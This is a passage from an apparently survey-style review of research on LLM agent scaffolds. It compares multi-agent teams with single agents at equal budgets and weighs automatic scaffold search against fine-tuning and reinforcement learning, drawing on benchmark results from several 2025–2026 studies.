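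0.040 − 0.236P

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect is zero at P ≈ 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45 per cent. But the 95 per cent interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could be far from there. The second number is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for results on the same benchmark being related. What remains significant is that teams score higher where one agent also scores higher, which does not imply a threshold. One agent was below 45 per cent on three of the six benchmarks, and teams gained a lot on only one of those. The rule did fit 94 per cent of 16 further pairs of model and benchmark, though with only 20 tasks for each.

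The study also reports that pooled agents amplify errors 17.2 times and lead-agent teams 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run. The share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. Lead agents did make teams less likely to overlook a fact they had already established, which happened in 8.3 per cent of cases, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 per cent for agents working alone. In the hybrid, misread messages and similar coordination failures occurred in 12.4 per cent of cases, compared with 1.8 per cent in lead-agent teams.

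Token budgets were probably less equal than the study intended. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every arrangement. But they also report that one agent achieved about three times as much success per token as a lead-agent team, although the two had almost the same average success rate (46.6 and 46.3 per cent). The success rates and the success per token can both be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens. A limit on iterations would allow this, because iterations can differ in length. The teams' losses on PlanCraft would then count even more against them, and some of the gain on Finance Agent could come from the extra tokens.

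The best team size is uncertain too. Kim and colleagues conclude from the growth in the number of turns that a fixed budget becomes too thin beyond three or four agents, but in their own test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so smaller teams may still use fewer tokens overall, and token use per agent doesn't measure the quality of the application.

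### One agent against teams with the same token limit

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, set a common limit on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on reasoning before it answers. They tested four models without tools on two sets of questions that require several facts. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

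| Arrangement | Limit of 100 tokens | Limit of 1,000 | Limit of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 29.0 | 41.8 | 42.6 |
| Planner, then workers in sequence | 36.4 | 37.9 | 38.7 |
| Planner, then workers in parallel | 32.2 | 36.9 | 39.9 |
| Workers with different roles | 36.3 | 38.1 | 42.3 |
| Debate between two agents | 37.0 | 38.8 | 42.0 |
| Independent answers and a judge | 28.0 | 33.3 | 42.0 |

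With 100 tokens, the models hardly reasoned. At 1,000 tokens, a single agent was clearly ahead of the teams on average. At 10,000, three kinds of team had nearly caught up, but none overtook it.

The single agent often used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed. On the harder questions, with a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many alone as in the sequential team. Debate did best in some tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the harder questions, with a limit of 5,000, it scored 47.0 per cent, against 41.9 for a single agent. Adding an instruction to consider how the question might be ambiguous raised the single agent's score to 45.5, which was most of the gain from debate.

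Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason to expect these results. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The data processing inequality then states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Rewriting information into messages can lose some of it but can't add any. A perfect reader of C would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of M.

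Real models use their context imperfectly, so a team could still outperform a single agent by putting the information into a more usable form. Tran and Kiela tested this by replacing some of the context's tokens with random ones. A single Qwen3 agent was ahead of the sequential team when 30 per cent of the tokens were replaced, but the team was clearly ahead at 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead but did not reverse it. The inequality also does not cover sub-agents that search the web or run tests, because what they find was never in C.

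The loss of information shows up in individual answers. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, a single agent correctly answered 124 of the harder questions that the sequential team got wrong, while the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. In 23 of those 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. The team also considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, which helped it find some answers and led it away from others.

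### How teams fail

Cemri and colleagues (2025) catalogued such failures in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), experts examined 150 tasks in five open-source frameworks for the first version and identified 14 kinds of failure. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that the later dataset has more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks. The failures fall into three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking of results. Clearer roles and better coordination were not enough to fix them. Cemri and colleagues argue that better models will not be enough either, because even capable individuals fail in a badly organised group.

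The catalogue lists failures in teams of agents, but it has no matching count for single agents, so it can't show how many of those failures the teams caused. Several of the 14 types of failure can happen with only one agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents' runs. Repeating a step was the most common failure, at 15.7 per cent, followed by an agent acting against its own stated reasoning, at 13.2 per cent. Ignoring another agent's input came to 1.9 per cent, and withholding information from another agent came to 0.8 per cent.

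Copied errors are more specific to teams. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases in which agents had to agree on a probability. In one, a round of mutual criticism eliminated an agent's correct minority view. In the other, the first agents in a pipeline found no substantial evidence, but the later ones produced a confident estimate without checking this. A reader who saw only the final answer could easily mistake either result for independent agreement.

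### Anthropic's research system

Companies report much larger gains from teams than those measured in these experiments. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes a lead agent that plans a search, starts several sub-agents and combines their findings. On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents did 90.2 per cent better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing up the companies, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

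The multi-agent system probably used far more tokens than the single agent. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that its multi-agent system succeeds largely by putting enough tokens into a problem. The BrowseComp correlation doesn't show that one agent could have used the extra tokens equally well. A team also has separate context windows, which together can hold material that would not fit into one.

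Early versions delegated poorly, starting as many as 50 sub-agents for a simple question. After a brief instruction to research the semiconductor shortage, one sub-agent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. The developers then had the lead agent give each sub-agent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. They also wrote rules for the amount of effort: one agent with three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. Running sub-agents and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90 per cent. Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit at the time, because fewer of its parts can be done independently.

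### A compiler from 16 agents

Eight months later, 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a large program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. Carlini describes the project in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The agents had no lead agent. Each one worked on its own copy of the code, claimed a task by writing a small text file into a shared folder, merged its changes into the common version, and released the task. The scaffold then started a new session with an empty context, in which the agent relied on notes and progress files from earlier sessions.

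After two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000, the agents had written a compiler of 100,000 lines. It could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three types of processor and passed 99 per cent of most compiler test suites. Willison reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and compared it to a "competent textbook implementation". The compiler still used GCC, an established compiler, for one part of starting Linux, and the programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC produced with all its optimisation switched off. By the end, adding new features often broke existing ones.

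Parallel work was easy while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. Compiling the Linux kernel was a single large task, so all 16 agents ran into the same fault, repaired it, and overwrote each other's repairs. The extra agents didn't help until Carlini had GCC compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler compile the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve the files from the new compiler, so agents could look for different faults in different files.

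Carlini had tried the project with earlier models. Opus 4.5 produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not build any large real program, which suggests that the better model mattered a great deal. Nobody tested a single agent by running one copy of the same loop, with the same notes and tests, for the same 2,000 sessions. That might take about 32 weeks instead of two, so the team of agents certainly saved time. A single agent would have avoided merge conflicts, and it is unknown whether its compiler would have been worse.

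*Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes an even larger effort, in which a coding agent directed more than 2,000 others to rewrite its own program in two weeks. They used over 200 billion tokens, about a hundred times as many as the compiler project. An animation of the recorded sessions shows 2,209 agents exchanging 16,758 messages, fewer than eight per agent, so most of the work must have needed little discussion. This report has no comparison run either.

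### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026, Anthropic described a scaffold for building whole applications over several hours. Its structure is borrowed from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. OE Global's *Anthropic details multi-agent harness for long-running applications* summarises the roles. A planner turns a short request into a detailed specification. A generator builds the features in stages, and an evaluator tests the running application in a browser against set criteria and returns criticism. The developers separated the generator from the evaluator because agents consistently overrated their own mediocre work.

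This case includes a comparison with a single agent, but the spending was unequal. According to Nextpoint, a software company that reviewed articles about the scaffold, a single agent produced unusable software for $9, while the three agents delivered a polished product for $200. For $200, the developers could have run the single agent 22 times and kept the best result, or had it keep testing and repairing its first attempt. The evaluator probably did contribute something that more money alone would not, because clicking through an application reveals faults that are hard to see in its code, but a single agent can also use a browser.

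The scaffold also divided the work into short "sprints" and sometimes restarted an agent with an empty context. According to Nextpoint's summary, Anthropic advises simplifying harnesses as models improve. Sprints, for example, are just overhead if a newer model can keep a long job in order without them.

### A proof from several instances of one model

The most impressive recent result comes with the least information about its scaffold. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which implies that quantum computers cannot answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer readings of the input than ordinary computers need. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) attributes the proof to an internal research system that ran instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system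 completed a proof on the third day, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice.

Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he does not know what role the harness played compared with the model. The proof is evidence of what the whole system can do, but without a description of how the instances divided the work, or a run of the same model in a plain loop with Lean, it is not evidence that using several agents helped.

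### Whether the arrangement or the spending explains the gain

For questions that fit comfortably into one context, the gain from using several agents comes mostly from using more compute. Tran and Kiela's result is the clearest evidence for this, and Anthropic's analysis of its own system also supports it. At equal budgets, the effect of the arrangement on such questions (the first bracket in the formula above) is about zero or negative.

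Finance Agent provides the strongest evidence that the arrangement of agents matters, but coordination explains only part of the gain. Pooled agents, which never exchanged messages, achieved about 20 of the 28 points that a lead agent added. Most of the gain came from several agents looking in different places, and the lead agent's planning and checking accounted for at most the other eight points. Separate searches are also part of the arrangement, but a simple part, and a single agent told to search as widely might do as well.

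A team can also make use of a large token budget. Tran and Kiela's single agent gained only half a point when its limit rose from 2,000 to 10,000 thinking tokens, so more tokens would not have helped it much in one pass. On the compiler project, agents working in separate sessions used two billion tokens on a program far too large for one context window. A single agent could work through the same sessions in sequence, but more slowly. On present evidence, the surest benefit of working in parallel is speed, which depends on having tasks that agents can do separately and a reliable way to check the results.

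## Experiments that compare or combine scaffolding with further training

A developer can improve an agent by changing its scaffold s, its weights θ, or both. Until recently, people improved scaffolds by hand, while an algorithm adjusted the weights. Researchers have now built programs that improve scaffolds automatically, so an experiment can compare automatic scaffold improvement and weight training on the same tasks, or apply one after the other.

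### Automatic search for a better scaffold

Scaffold search works in a cycle much like training. A program runs an agent on a set of tasks. A language model then reads the records of the failed runs and proposes a change to the agent's instructions or code. The program reruns the tasks and keeps the change if the score rises. A training algorithm calculates from the scores how to adjust each weight, whereas in scaffold search the weights θ stay fixed and a model has to infer what went wrong from the text of a run.

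Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, searched for better prompts. Each round has four steps:

1. Pick an earlier version of the prompts and run it on a few training tasks.
2. Collect the scores, along with any text the evaluation produced, such as a compiler's error messages.
3. Give a model the current prompt, the records and this feedback, and have it rewrite the prompt.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks. If it does better than the old one, add it to the pool and score it on a larger validation set.

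GEPA also keeps versions that are best on particular tasks, because a search that always continued from the version with the best average could get stuck. Suppose version A solves the first two of three validation tasks and version B solves only the third. The search continues from A with probability 2/3 and from B with probability 1/3, so later prompts can still include a lesson found only in B.

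One of the improved systems answers questions by searching twice. Its original prompt for the second search was just an instruction to write a query from the question and a summary of the first result. The new prompt included an explanation that the query should look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the summary gave the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

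*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to the scaffold's code. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, writes the new scaffolds and can search a folder containing the code, scores and full records of every earlier attempt. A typical search tests about 60 scaffolds in 20 rounds and takes a few hours. Evaluating one scaffold can produce up to 10 million tokens of records. Access to these records seems to help Claude Code write better scaffolds. On text classification, the median scaffold scored 50.0 per cent when Claude Code could read the records, and about 35 per cent when it had only the code and scores, with or without summaries.

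Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, started from a coding agent whose only tool was a shell. With each edit, a model must write down which tasks the edit should fix and which it might break. These predictions are checked in the next round, and the program reverses edits that failed. Ten rounds took about 32 hours. The model predicted fixes fairly reliably but predicted breakages poorly.

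| Search | Tasks | Model | Best starting scaffold | After the search | Same tasks for search and test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | text classification | GPT-OSS-120B | 40.9% | 48.6% | no |
| Lee and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.7% | 76.4% | yes |
| Lee and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.7% | 37.6% | yes |
| Lin and colleagues | Terminal-Bench 2 | GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 77.0% | yes |
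| Lin and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.4 | 75.2% | 75.6% | no |

The last column matters because a search that tries many scaffolds tends to pick one that was partly lucky. Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, give a limit for this effect. If a search compares K scaffolds, and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of σ, the winner's score exceeds its true level on average by at most

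σ√(2 ln K)

Terminal-Bench 2 has 89 tasks. If repeated runs disagree on 13 per cent of them, as Liu and Han found on other coding tasks, σ is about 1.9 points when each scaffold attempts every task twice. The limit for ten scaffolds is then about 4 points, so luck could account for at most about 4 of the 7.3 points that Lin and colleagues gained on this benchmark. The gain with Opus 4.6 was one or two tasks, and luck could easily account for all of it.

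A search can also produce edits that suit only the tasks it used. On SWE-bench Verified, Lin and colleagues' new scaffold solved just two more of the 500 tasks than the starting one, though it used 12 per cent fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench 2, it raised the scores of three other families of models by 5.1 to 10.1 points. Lin and colleagues conclude that the scaffold contains general engineering experience. But those models attempted the same 89 tasks that the search had used, so their higher scores are little evidence that the scaffold would help on new tasks.

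Lee and colleagues tested transfer to new tasks and new models. Using GPT-OSS-20B, they searched for a scaffold that looks up solved mathematics problems and puts them in the model's context. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, the scaffold raised the scores of that model and four others by 1.6 to 8.7 points, with an average of 4.7. A standard keyword search of the same collection added 3.4 points, so the automatically designed part contributed the other 1.3.

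*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that search can help on new tasks. The team used one set of tasks to propose edits, another to choose between versions, and a third for a single final test. Final scores beat the starting scaffold's by 9.0 points on GAIA2, a test for general assistants, 9.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the GAIA2 tasks used to choose between versions, AutoSaddler reached 72.3 per cent after about 1,000 task runs, while GEPA reached 64.6 and Meta-Harness 61.5 after about 2,800 each. But in Lee and colleagues' own text-classification test, Meta-Harness was far ahead of GEPA. Each team's method won its own comparison, so it is too early to rank them.

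The most useful kind of edit probably depends on the task. Lin and colleagues added the parts of their final scaffold to the original agent one at a time. The new tools, long-term memory and run-management code each helped, but the new system prompt alone made the agent worse. GEPA's gains came from editing prompts, but mostly in systems that make a few model calls in a fixed order, where the wording of each prompt probably matters more.

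### Prompt search against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has the model attempt the same task several times, compares each attempt's score with the group's average, and adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. On Qwen3 8B, a small open model, GRPO used 24,000 runs. GEPA outperformed it by an average of 6 per cent across six tasks, and by up to 20 per cent. GEPA also used up to 35 times fewer runs, or about 700 at the lowest.

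GRPO gets little more than a low score from a failed run. GEPA's model can read the whole record of the run, including the error message, and may correct a misunderstanding with one new sentence in the prompt. This only works if the model can already carry out that instruction. GRPO can also reinforce behaviour that nobody has managed to describe.

The number of runs is only part of the cost. GRPO also has to update the weights, while GEPA uses a model to read records and write prompts, and a longer prompt adds tokens to every later call. The GRPO training was also short by current standards, since Agrawal and colleagues cite projects that used hundreds of thousands of runs. Their result is good evidence for prompt search when runs are expensive or few, but it does not show which method would be ahead after much longer training.

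### OpenAI's training and METR's scaffolds

In an older comparison, by contrast, further training helped more than a better scaffold. In 2024, METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy agent tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions from GAIA. In a basic scaffold with a shell and Python, the version with only pre-training succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30 per cent. METR then improved the scaffold and reached 38 per cent, but this gain was not statistically significant.

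METR spent only a day or two writing prompts for the untrained version, so better prompts might have reduced OpenAI's 25-point lead over it. The last step of METR's own work also involved training, because the scaffold had the model propose eight actions at a time and a second model, fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings, chose one. Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did worse than METR's basic one.

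The result suggested that a model had to learn instruction-following and basic agent skills in training before a scaffold could add much. Current models have these skills on release, and in some recent experiments improving the scaffold has helped far more than further training. In *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2026) improved a small Qwen model's scaffold for seven kinds of office and programming work, such as payroll audits and budget approvals. The model's average success rate rose from 29.2 to 78.0 per cent. With the original scaffold, light fine-tuning on a stronger model's successful runs raised it only to 35.5 per cent.

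The two studies probably differ because their agents lacked different things. GPT-4 fresh from pre-training had not learned to follow instructions, while Yu and colleagues' model could follow them but lacked the tools and rules its tasks required. On one task, detecting faults in sensor data, the new scaffold raised success from 0.6 to 89.4 per cent. The amount of training also differed enormously, since OpenAI had much more data and computing power than a team making a small adapter.

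### Where one scaffold search stopped

Tian and colleagues looked for a way to tell in advance whether to change the scaffold or the weights. Their main test, DeepPlanning, asks an agent to plan a trip of several days, using tools to look up flights, hotels and attractions. A program scores the final plan from 0 to 1. They used 48 tasks for all decisions and kept another 72 for reporting. Each run that scored below 0.5 received the first label in this list that applied:

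| Failure | Sign in the record |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | the agent's searches support no more than half of the plan's factual claims, or the agent finished with unresolved items |
| Interference by the scaffold | the scaffold's checks repeatedly blocked the agent, or it had to force its way past a checkpoint |
| Poor control of the run | the agent repeated a call three times, used at least 90 per cent of its steps, or the scaffold ended the run |
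| Poor plan | none of the above; nearly always a delivered plan with a low score |

Kimi K3 then read statistics about the runs and proposed scaffold edits for two smaller models. On the 72 new tasks, Qwen3.5-4B improved from 0.16 to 0.30 and Qwen3.5-9B from 0.32 to 0.44. For the 4B model, the share of development runs with poor control fell from 64 to 37 per cent. The share with poor plans rose from 10 to 28 per cent, because many runs that would previously have got stuck now ended with a poor plan. For the 9B model, control failures fell from 39 to 17 per cent and poor plans stayed at about 25 per cent.

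The ceiling in the paper's title is that the search keeps removing failures in how the agent conducts the run, but not those in which it completes the run and writes a poor plan. A missing plan scores zero, so the average score is S = rq, where r is the share of runs that deliver a plan and q is the average score of delivered plans. If q stays fixed, removing the first kind of failure can raise S only to q, even if every run delivers a plan.

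For the 4B model, r rose from 0.59 to 0.88 and q from 0.266 to 0.332. Better delivery contributed 0.266 × 0.29 = 0.077 to the total gain, and the higher q contributed 0.88 × 0.066 = 0.058. But on development tasks where the model delivered a plan both before and after the search, the average rose by only 0.011. Most of the rise in q therefore came from a change in which tasks had plans rather than from better planning.

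Tian and colleagues attribute the ceiling to their search, not to scaffolding in general. The statistics Kimi K3 received mainly covered the scaffold's checks and did not include which requirements the plans had failed. A first attempt to supply that information for another model produced no measurable gain. The 9B model's delivered plans did improve, from 0.309 to 0.392, so the scaffold could affect a plan's quality as well as its delivery.

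### What weight training added

The next step was to train low-rank adapters (LoRA) on the models' own best runs in the improved scaffold, only 82 for the 4B model and 98 for the 9B. In the original scaffold, the better adapter for each model raised the score on new tasks by about 0.13, roughly as much as the scaffold search had. For the 9B model, training reduced poor plans, a failure the search had not fixed, from 28 to 5 per cent of runs. The 4B adapter mainly taught the model to finish its plans and didn't reduce the share of poor ones.

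The 4B model scored 0.379 on new tasks with both the adapter and the improved scaffold, compared with 0.290 with the adapter alone and 0.297 with the scaffold alone. The 9B model scored 0.454 with the adapter alone and 0.449 with both, so the improved scaffold gave no further gain once the model had the adapter.

To test whether the content of the runs mattered, Tian and colleagues trained a placebo adapter for the 9B model. They used the same recipe and texts but shuffled the outputs, so that each context was paired with an output from some other step. The placebo scored 0.227 below the untrained model on new tasks, and its runs went on for 52 to 65 rounds instead of 19. If the real adapter's gain had come only from additional training, or from practice with the format and vocabulary of travel plans, the placebo should have helped too.

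The placebo rules out those explanations, but it was a rather weak comparison, because learning to give irrelevant outputs would harm almost any agent. It also doesn't show that good training data required the improved scaffold. A test of that would compare the adapter with one trained on equally successful runs from the original scaffold.

### From prompting to reasoning models

Developers were training prompted behaviour into models' weights long before they searched for scaffolds automatically. Step-by-step reasoning began as a request in the prompt, and agents first used tools by following worked examples. Tian and colleagues list several early efforts to train these behaviours into models. In 2022, STaR trained models on their own outputs after filtering out the failures. In 2023, FireAct and AgentTuning trained small models on records of GPT-4 acting as an agent. In 2024, *Distilling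 System 2 into System 1* trained models to gain the benefit of prompting methods while answering in a single turn.

Current reasoning models write long reasoning before they answer, without being asked, because developers have trained them to do so with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek (2026) also trained DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to adjust its reasoning effort according to a line in the system prompt, which sets the effort from 1 to 100. During training, long reasoning reduced the model's reward, but by less when the number was higher. Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increases the model's average on eight reasoning tests from 67.1 to 76.3 per cent and uses about 2.5 times as many output tokens. The line is ordinary text in the context, but it controls the length of the reasoning so precisely only because of this training.

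*Harness-Zero* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole scaffold. It trains Qwen3.5-9B on guidance from an improved scaffold, then removes that scaffold and runs the model in mini-swe-agent with only a shell. The two scaffolds accept different actions. If the improved scaffold has a tool for editing spreadsheets, for example, a model trained on its records would learn to call a tool that doesn't exist in mini-swe-agent. To avoid this, another agent reads the improved scaffold's guidance and converts it, one response at a time, into corrections that mini-swe-agent can run. On spreadsheet work, tasks across several applications, and a chemistry problem, the trained model kept the benefit of the improved scaffold after it was removed.

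In a second test by Tian and colleagues, on website tasks from WebArena-Lite, scaffold search raised Qwen3.5-9B's success on 117 new tasks from 25.6 to 34.4 per cent. Most of the gain during the search came from one edit, which kept the last two web pages in the context instead of one. Here, adapters trained on successful runs did not add to the gain from the new scaffold, and they did not reproduce it in the original scaffold. This makes sense, because an adapter cannot supply the contents of a page that is no longer in the context.

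Tian and colleagues conclude from these two tests that training can absorb edits that change what a model writes, but that edits that change what it receives have to stay in the scaffold. Two tests are limited evidence, and a model could learn to take notes on a page before the page disappears.

### When copying a better model backfires

Yu and colleagues expected training to add to their 49-point gain from scaffold search. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 93.6 per cent in the scaffold they developed for Qwen, compared with Qwen's 78.0. They therefore fine-tuned Qwen on Gemini's successful runs in that scaffold, mixed with some of Qwen's own. Qwen's score fell on all seven tasks, by 4.2 to 29.9 points, and its average dropped to 63.1 per cent. A Gemma model, tested on one task, fell from 55.6 to 41.1 per cent.

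The training did transfer some knowledge. Qwen used the scaffold's added instructions for calculations in 31 per cent of its runs before training and in 76 per cent afterwards. But it also began to plan badly. In one payroll audit, it found the right answer, then kept checking its work until the run ended without submitting it. According to Yu and colleagues, Qwen had copied Gemini's way of planning without being able to carry it out, and so no longer suited a scaffold designed around its earlier habits.

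Their figures support only part of this explanation. Planning errors rose from 1.1 to 14.6 per cent of failures. If these shares apply to all failed runs, planning errors rose from about 0.2 to 5.4 per cent of runs, which explains around a third of the 14.9-point loss. Yu and colleagues also report that missing knowledge fell slightly as a share of failures, from 46.2 to 44.5 per cent. Because there were many more failures, it still rose from about 10 to 16 per cent of runs.

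The same recipe had helped in the original scaffold, even though planning errors increased there too. A simpler explanation is that imitation always did some damage, but the knowledge it added outweighed the damage in the original scaffold. The improved scaffold already supplied much of that knowledge, so training had less to add.

Yu and colleagues then let Qwen do each task itself, found the step where it went wrong, and had Gemini rewrite only that step. Training on these corrections avoided the large losses and raised the average score by 1.7 points to 79.7 per cent, though scores vary by about that much between runs. Tian and colleagues' successful adapters had also learned from a model's own runs.

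### Improving both in turn

Several systems from 2026 alternate between scaffold search and weight updates, including WHALE and Co-Harness, which Tian and colleagues mention. *CoTrace* (2026) examines which runs such a system should use for training. Failed runs go to the scaffold search, and the model trains only on successful runs from the scaffold that the system has adopted. The system changes either the scaffold or the model, not both at once, and uses results on a set of 102 command-line tasks to decide whether to accept each change.

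This method raised the number of tasks Qwen3.5-9B solved from 78 to 88, out of 102. Scaffold changes accounted for 4 of the 10 additional tasks and weight changes for 6. A version with reinforcement learning reached 90. Scaffold search alone raised the number from 77 to 81, although it used about half as much computing per round. These totals are probably somewhat too high, because the same tasks were used both to select the changes and to measure the result.

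The choice of training data mattered more than the amount. When the model trained on 149 to 308 successful runs per round from all the scaffolds the search had tried, the system rejected every weight update. When it trained on 30 to 50 runs from the adopted scaffold, the system accepted two of five updates. The smaller set also differed in other ways, such as including fresh runs and only one run per task, so matching the scaffold may not be the only reason for the improvement. Training the 4B model on successful runs didn't increase the number of tasks it solved, while reinforcement learning increased it by 12.

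The 9B experiments from CoTrace and from Tian and colleagues, and the 4B experiment, include all four combinations of old or new weights with the old or new scaffold. Yu and colleagues applied the same imitation training recipe in each scaffold, which gives a similar comparison.

| Experiment | Neither changed | New scaffold only | New weights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, 4B, score | 0.164 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.379 |
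| Tian and colleagues, 9B, score | 0.323 | 0.442 | 0.454 | 0.449 |
| *CoTrace*, 9B, first stages, tasks solved | 78 | 82 | 82 | 86 |
| Yu and colleagues, imitation, per cent | 29.2 | 78.0 | 35.5 | 63.1 |

In all of these cases, the combined gain from scaffolding and training was no larger than the sum of their separate gains. CoTrace's gains added up exactly, and the 4B model's nearly did. Tian and colleagues' 9B model got almost the whole benefit from either change alone, and Yu and colleagues' model did worse with both than with one alone. Adding the separately measured gains will therefore often overestimate the combined gain.

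The benefit of training could also depend on the scaffold. CoTrace's fine-tuned model did no better than the untrained one on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the original scaffold. On SWE-bench Lite, it solved 24.7 per cent of problems in mini-swe-agent, compared with 34.7 per cent for the untrained model, but 35.0 per cent in the scaffold developed alongside it. Much of the difference between the two scaffolds came from runs that ended without any repair, which fell from 155 to 64 out of 300. The version trained with reinforcement learning transferred better, solving 36.7 per cent in mini-swe-agent and 41.0 per cent in its own scaffold.

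### Models trained for one scaffold or for many

Companies can produce the same dependence if they train a model mainly in their own product. The largest reported example is in *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on long tasks such as developing a game or researching a company. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8 per cent in the researchers' own scaffold and 71.3 per cent in Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK. The researchers suggest that Anthropic had trained the model and designed the SDK to suit each other.

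Their other results are less clear. GPT-5.2 gained only 1.3 points in OpenAI's scaffold, while two models from other companies, GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, gained 10.6 and 8.6 points in Anthropic's. Li and colleagues suspect that the developers of these two models trained them for Anthropic's scaffold. That scaffold may instead have been better for these tasks than Li and colleagues' own, although Kimi K2 and GPT-5.2 lost several points in it. The comparison covered only ten scenarios, and METR's later test of Opus 4.5 found no clear difference between Claude Code and a plain ReAct loop. A 20-point advantage is therefore unlikely to be typical of native scaffolds.

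DeepSeek took the opposite approach and trained V4.1-Flash in many scaffolds, including several versions of Claude Code. It also merged the weights from separate training runs. It then tested the finished model in eight set-ups from six families of scaffold:

| Scaffold | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent | 74.2% | 90.3% |
| DeepSeek's own, minimal mode | 72.6% | 90.6% |
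| DeepSeek's own, standard mode | 70.5% | 85.8% |
| Claude Code | 69.8% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek's own, third mode | 67.6% | 85.8% |
| Pi | 66.2% | 86.1% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 84.1% |
| OpenCode | 65.5% | 85.0% |

DeepSeek concludes that the model's abilities transfer well across scaffolds. The model works in all eight, but its scores on DeepSWE, a software-engineering test, span 8.7 points, which is enough to change its place in a ranking. Every scaffold in the table except mini-swe-agent and Codex appears in DeepSeek's training charts. The model averaged 69.9 per cent on DeepSWE and 87.2 on Terminal-Bench in those two, and 68.7 and 86.9 in the other six. So it did not do noticeably better in the scaffolds it had probably practised with most. It did best in the two simplest set-ups, which suggests that the remaining differences come more from the scaffolds than from familiarity.

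No version of V4.1-Flash was trained in only one scaffold, so the test can't show that the variety caused this steadiness. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), cited by Tian and colleagues, gives some support for that explanation. It found that models cope better with changes to their tools if their training takes the scaffold into account.

### What remains of the distinction

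When a developer improves a model and its scaffold together, it is usually easy to tell whether a particular change affected the model or the scaffold. Working out how much each contributes to the finished agent's ability is much harder, because the scaffold produces the runs that the model trains on, and the trained model then determines which scaffold edits help.

Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving*, took this further by training one model both to do the task and to edit its own scaffold. At each step, Qwen3-8B can submit an answer or edit the files that contain its instructions, memory and search code. Reinforcement learning rewards the quality of the final answer, including in runs where the model edited the scaffold first, so the skill of editing is trained into the weights. At the end of each phase, a separate program keeps the best edit in the scaffold.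 On a test of matching symptoms to diseases, Qwen3-8B did about as well as the larger GPT-OSS-120B running in a scaffold from Meta-Harness.

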